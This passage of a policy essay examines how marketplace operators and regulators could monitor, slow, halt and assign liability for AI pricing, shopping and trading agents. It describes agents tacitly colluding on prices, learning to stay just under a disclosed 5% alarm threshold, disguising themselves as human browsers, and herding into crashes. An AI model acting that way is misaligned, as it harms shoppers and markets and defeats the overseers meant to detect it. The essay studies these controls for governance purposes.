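Limiting how often agents change their prices could encourage undercutting by delaying competitors' responses, but the delay may have to be long. In the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting brought in an extra $5,000 for one week and then cost $4,000 in every later week. If the competitor takes k weeks to respond, undercutting pays only when δᵏ is below 5/9, where δ is again the weight a seller gives to next week's profit. The delay would have to be at least six weeks for a seller with a δ of 0.9, and at least 59 weeks for one with a δ of 0.99. A limit of one price change a day would hardly affect agents with a δ that high, and Germany's limit of one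 price rise a day seems to have increased petrol margins.

Delays work better against stampedes like the one Reid and colleagues describe, in which shopping agents all switch to whichever insurer or energy company has just cut its price. The company raises its price to cope with the rush, the agents all leave for the next cheapest company, and the cycle repeats. If 100,000 households' agents each had to wait a random time of up to 30 days before switching, about 3,300 would switch each day, and the company could adjust gradually.

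An operator can also control how agents get whatever is scarce. On the marketplace, this is mainly the top position on the page. Giving it to the cheapest offer rewards price cuts, while auctioning it adds to every seller's costs. For a shared computing budget or a queue, the operator can charge fees or set quotas. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can replace such rules, because an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to others whose agents don't. They cite older research which found that people can sustain shared resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties.

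The operator can halt the agents quickly, but it has to decide what happens to prices during the halt. If it freezes prices after a slow rise, shoppers keep paying the overcharge until the halt ends. It would do better to make sellers set prices by hand or to return prices to an earlier level, though that level may be too low if the factory has since raised its own prices.

Expulsion is the last resort. If the marketplace expels one seller, its customers go to the other nine, who charge much the same, and expelling all ten leaves no one selling blenders. Banning the agents but letting the sellers stay is less drastic, but it works only if the marketplace can tell whether a person or a program is changing the prices.

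*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping the triggers for such measures secret, as do Reid and colleagues. If the marketplace discloses that a 5% price rise in a week sets off an alarm, agents may learn to raise prices by 4.9%. But a seller suspended under a secret rule can't know how to comply and can't easily appeal. The marketplace could publish the kind of behaviour it looks for, keep the exact threshold secret, and let an independent reviewer check that it applies the same threshold to everyone.

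### Whether leaving agents unwatched is a design choice

On one argument, a marketplace company that lets agents interact without monitoring them has made a decision about its product and should answer for the result. The company might reply that it only provides a venue and that the sellers choose their prices. But a company that opens a swimming pool doesn't push anyone into the water either, and most people would still hold it responsible for having no lifeguard, because it invited the swimmers, charged them for entry and was the only party able to watch the whole pool.

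The argument is stronger if the company also supplies the pricing tools. Amazon, for example, gives sellers a free tool that can automatically match the lowest competing price, and it can notify their software when a competitor's offer changes. Such features are useful and often lower prices, but they also make it easy to match every price cut immediately, which removes the reward for cutting. A classified ads site that only displays what sellers type contributes much less to this problem.

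An operator that is liable only for harm it knew about is legally safer if it doesn't monitor, as Prodigy's competitor CompuServe found in the 1990s. Treating the lack of monitoring as a fault in itself would remove that advantage.

It is harder to decide how much the operator should owe. A pool owner who fails to hire a lifeguard isn't responsible for a heart attack that no lifeguard could have treated. Similarly, if reasonable monitoring would have caught the price rise after three months and the overcharge lasted twelve, the operator is responsible for only the last nine months, or $900,000 of the $1.2 million that shoppers lost. Making it pay the full amount would require a separate economic argument that it can prevent the harm most cheaply.

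### The operator's other interests

Operators usually earn more when there is more activity. Suppose the marketplace takes a 10% commission and shoppers keep buying as many blenders as before. An overcharge of $100,000 a month brings the company another $10,000. If a control that removes nine-tenths of the overcharge costs $12,000 a month to run, the company would give up $21,000 a month, including $9,000 in lost commission, to save shoppers $90,000. It would give up less if high prices drive shoppers away, but a company with no liability would still need a strong concern for its reputation to run the control.

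The operator of a social network for agents is tempted to count every agent. Moltbook looked far more impressive with 1.5 million agents than with 17,000 owners, and removing duplicate agents would have eliminated most of its apparent growth.

Operators can also misuse safety rules against competitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop from a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said Comet disguised its agent as a person browsing and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity accused Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, of bullying and of wanting to keep showing people advertisements. Both may be right, since disguised agents make fraud harder to detect and Amazon loses money when agents ignore advertisements.

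Zhang and Xu (2026) write in *Delegation Rights* that the same technical restriction can protect safety and shut out competition. They study who should decide whether customers may let an agent use their accounts for them. In their model, the customer, the company that provides the agent, and the platform must each invest before knowing exactly how the others will behave.

If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a large share of the benefit. Economists call this hold-up. Say a vendor spends $50,000 adapting its pricing agent to one marketplace and expects to earn $80,000 from it. Once the vendor has spent the money, the marketplace can demand $60,000 for continued access. The vendor will pay, because $20,000 is better than nothing. But it will have lost $30,000 overall, so a vendor that foresees this demand won't adapt its agent.

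Giving the user an unconditional right to employ an agent solves the hold-up problem but leaves the vendor with too little reason to spend money on safety, since much of the damage from a careless agent falls on the platform, other users or outsiders. Zhang and Xu find that the case for user control is stronger where most of the value comes from what users and vendors contribute, and the case for platform control is stronger where security, identity or other people's privacy matters most.

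Strict duties could also drive agents elsewhere. The marketplace's ten sellers profit from high prices, so they have reason to move to a site that doesn't check for them. But shoppers prefer low prices and sellers need shoppers, so a strict marketplace could gain customers if people notice the difference. That won't help with a harm such as a market crash, because an investor choosing a trading platform on an ordinary day can't tell which one would work better in a panic. *Distributional AGI Safety* raises a similar concern about agents. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win business from careful ones unless buyers will pay extra for a certified one.

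### Where nobody runs the platform

If the ten sellers leave the marketplace and trade from their own websites, no company can limit all their agents. Reid and colleagues give an organisation in this position two options. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, such as answering questions from an approved list, or it can join voluntary identity and reputation schemes and deal only with agents that have also joined. Neither option restrains sellers who are content with high prices.

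Some companies still control some of the systems that agents act through. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let some Australian bank customers authorise an AI agent to make purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop, its bank and the customer's bank can tell that an agent rather than the cardholder is paying. A card network could use that information to slow a surge of purchases by agents across thousands of websites. It could do very little about agents that set prices, because changing a price involves no payment.

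The difficulty of verifying agents' identities illustrates why such schemes are slow to develop. The technical standards for giving an agent a verifiable credential are mature, but there is no widely trusted body to issue them. Reid and colleagues compare these credentials with the certificates that let a browser confirm which website it has reached. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, made those certificates nearly universal, but no one has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider no one can reliably notify everyone who might check it.

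Some of the shared infrastructure now has few human authors. Agents find many of their tools in public directories. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a product-comparison tool in such a directory gives misleading results, there may be no review board to remove it.

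Failures that cross platforms cause trouble even when every platform has an operator. Suppose agents on five marketplaces use the same free tool to estimate demand. The tool's estimates are reasonable, but they change for every agent at once, so thousands of agents order the same goods and suppliers run out. Each operator sees an unusually busy day on its own marketplace. If one operator pauses its agents, it loses a day's sales while the shortage continues on the other four marketplaces.

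Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a cascade like this. They say the pieces of a joint response exist separately. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software directories can return to an earlier version, and computer security teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. But operators have no forum for combining these pieces and no legal protection for acting jointly. It is also unclear what protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business.

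Operators have reason to worry about the legal risk of halting agents. A seller that loses a week's income could sue for breach of contract, and five competing marketplaces that agree to suspend the same vendors might look like a cartel organising a boycott. A legislature could remove much of this risk by protecting operators that halt agents in good faith under a plan approved in advance. The US Congress did something comparable in 2015 when it exempted companies from antitrust claims over sharing information about hacking. An operator should probably lose this protection if it exempts its own agents from the halt.

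### What a regulator adds

A regulator with the right powers can demand records from every marketplace, including companies that would never share them with each other. It could discover that the ten sellers learned to match price cuts on one site before they did so on the next. It can also hold every marketplace to the same rule, so that a strict one doesn't lose sellers to a lax one.

In finance, a public regulator, the SEC, can suspend all trading on American exchanges for up to 90 days unless the president objects. Nobody seems to have a comparable power over agents that set prices or shop on ordinary websites.

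Some regulators can also act when no one has broken a rule, which is important for addressing collective harm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if something about the market restricts competition, without having to accuse any seller. But a full investigation may take 18 months, or 24 if the authority extends it. At $100,000 a month, the ten sellers would together collect an extra $1.8 million in 18 months.

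A regulator's orders generally stop at the border too. If British authorities paused AI traders in London, the same firms might keep selling related shares in Amsterdam or New York. German authorities could regulate petrol prices effectively because drivers rarely cross a border to fill up, but an agent can easily move to a foreign website.

Regulators rarely bear the cost of their own failures. London Capital & Finance, a British investment firm, collapsed in January 2019, when about 11,600 investors had some £237 million at stake. An official inquiry found that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms and markets, had not supervised it properly. British law protects the FCA from most claims for damages, and taxpayers funded a special scheme that repaid many investors up to £68,000 each. The protection has good reasons behind it, since a regulator that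 feared a lawsuit after every mistake might ban anything risky. But it would also give a regulator in charge of the whole less financial reason to act in time than a liable marketplace would have.

### What British regulators say about trading agents

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has considered the problem in more detail than most authorities. One of its concerns is that many AI traders could react alike. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, raised this in May 2024. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that trading agents could collude undetected or make an external shock worse. He stressed rigorous testing and said heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

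That approach makes the deployer responsible, which works well when one firm's agent misbehaves. But if forty firms' agents all sell in the same minute for sensible reasons, each head of trading can show that their firm's agent passed its tests.

In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. If the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to raise it with the firms first and then with regulators (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, saying it was running simulations and studying herding, in which many traders act the same way at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

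Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest statement on 30 June in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum in Sintra. She said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. The danger is greater if their objectives drift away from what their owners or the public want. Breeden therefore thinks the question is no longer only whether each firm can use its models well, but also whether "the system" can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

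The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also examine three safeguards: markets resilient enough to cope with agents, agents whose objectives include public policy goals, and controls such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market.

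Giving agents a public goal firm by firm would be difficult. If one agent held on to falling shares for the sake of stability while its competitors sold, its owner would lose money and prices would still fall almost as far. The goal would have to be mandatory for every large trader, and someone would have to check that each firm had included it in its agents.

The trigger for the kill switch should depend on what is happening in the market, because officials would lose valuable minutes trying to establish whether a model was defective. Breeden described the switch as a response to "faulty AI models" that cause a market meltdown, but agents could cause a crash like the 2010 Flash Crash without any fault in their models. The dealers who withdrew in 2010 were mostly following sensible limits.

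Breeden was also concerned about agents that shop and pay for people. Authorities will have to decide how a customer consents to a series of purchases, who is liable for a mistaken or fraudulent one, and how to prevent AI companies and payment firms from building closed systems that exclude one another. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

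In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers reported the speech for Reuters as a signal that special rules were needed, after years in which British officials had called the existing ones sufficient. Breeden was more cautious in the speech itself, saying that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", and did not propose a specific rule or say who should operate a kill switch.

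Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a Bank of England speech titled "Principals and Agents". He said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (reported in Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026)). Later that month the Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning about agents that respond to the same information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). These warnings are about what could happen and don't contradict what Hall told the committee a year earlier, but they suggest that the Bank now considers the risk more pressing.

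If new rules were made for trading firms, the FCA would have to enforce many of them. In September 2025 it said that it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing ones, including rules that make named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. In January 2026 it began a review of how AI could change financial services for ordinary customers. Its approach avoids rules that become outdated within a year, and it makes someone accountable in every firm. But each named manager is accountable for only one firm, so the approach has the same weakness as Hall's warning to heads of trading. The FCA can also require a trading venue to suspend trading in a particular share or other financial instrument, which would stop both AI and human traders from trading it there.

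### Designs that combine operators and regulators

Most proposals divide the work between the company that runs the environment and an outside authority. One of the most detailed is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. It mainly addresses the risk that many limited agents could pool their skills and together become as capable as people at almost everything, without anyone noticing when it happened. The design is for a large future network, but much of it could apply to ten pricing agents.

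The agents would trade in a monitored market, connected to the open internet only through controlled channels. Each would have an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. If the market became unstable, automatic controls would first raise costs or slow requests for a few agents, and only then pause all non-essential activity. Trained human overseers, independent of one another, could investigate and intervene. Outside the market, governments would set liability rules and standards, and insurers would charge riskier agents more.

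One of the financial controls is a deposit that an agent would put down before taking on an important task, and would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The ten pricing agents did neither, so they would keep their deposits. Another control, a fee for harmful side effects, doesn't depend on fault. In the paper's example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant text pays a high fee because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everybody. An equivalent fee for pricing agents would be hard to set, since nobody can say how much each agent adds to the overcharge. The market would have to charge every agent according to the total overcharge, as Segerson proposed for river pollution.

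The design also concentrates a lot of power. Whoever controls the identity register and the pause button could use them against competitors, and *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or a group of agents, might capture these controls. The paper calls for ways to keep the overseers accountable but doesn't say what those ways would be. Many of the paper's measures still need to be developed.

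Zhang and Xu want to limit the operator's power instead. Under what they call certified delegation, an agent gets protected access to a platform if its user has authorised it and can withdraw that permission, its actions can be audited, and it respects limits on data and request rates. The platform can't turn away an agent merely for being automated, but it can still block any agent that doesn't meet these requirements. In their simulations, this led to a lower total loss than giving either the platform or the user full control. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the result shows that certification can work better but doesn't estimate how often it would.

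Certification would stop a marketplace from calling a competitor's agent unsafe without evidence. But if all ten pricing agents met these conditions and still caused harm together, the marketplace would have less freedom to remove them than it has now, because sellers could point to their certificates. The standard would need an explicit exception that lets the operator slow or pause certified agents when their combined behaviour is harmful.

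Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance rather than law, and it assigns most of the work to the organisations that deploy agents. The January 2026 edition covers assessing and limiting risks before deployment, keeping people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls throughout an agent's life, and helping users act responsibly. An organisation might give an agent access to only a few tools, require a person's approval before an irreversible step, and release it gradually. This is sensible advice for a company that runs its own agents, but a seller could follow all of it and still take part in an overcharge, because the limits would apply to an agent that had done nothing wrong. The May revision prompts organisations to think about other companies' agents, but as guidance it can't make a seller give up a profit.

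Supervised self-regulation would treat the marketplace much as American law treats stock exchanges, which enforce their own rules under the SEC's supervision. The operator would propose how to detect matched price cuts and when to slow its agents down, because it understands the technology and can act quickly. Since commissions could influence the operator's decisions, the regulator would approve the plan, see the secret thresholds, run its own test sellers and take over if the operator ignored its own alarms.

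*Distributional AGI Safety* refers to a variant called "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight and certify that companies meet public safety goals. Competition might produce better monitoring software than a government department could write. But if the supervised companies choose and pay their overseers, competition might also reward the most lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The government would need to be able to test the overseers itself and withdraw their licences.

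The table applies each design to the marketplace.

| Design | Watch | Stop | Report | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored market (*Distributional AGI Safety*) | The market's software and independent overseers | Automatic controls first, then overseers | The software alerts overseers, and a restricted hub collects incidents | Agents' deposits if there is fault; otherwise fees or insurance |
| Certified delegation (Zhang and Xu) | The certifier checks each agent, and the platform watches its own system | The platform blocks agents that fail the standard, and users can withdraw permission | Vendors keep records open to audit | Vendors, as far as certification holds them accountable |
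| Singapore's framework | Each seller watches its own agent | Each seller | Mostly within each organisation | Whoever is liable under existing law |
| Supervised self-regulation | The marketplace, with checks by the regulator | The marketplace, or the regulator if it fails to act | The marketplace to the regulator | The marketplace, if the law makes it liable for ignoring its duties |

Payment is the least developed part of all four. A fund could compensate shoppers without anyone having to prove fault. If the marketplace sells $1 billion of goods a year, a 0.1% levy on sales would raise $1 million, enough to refund ten months of the blender overcharge. The regulator would have to decide when shoppers qualify, because a marketplace that both ran the fund and judged the claims would save money by finding that prices had been fair.
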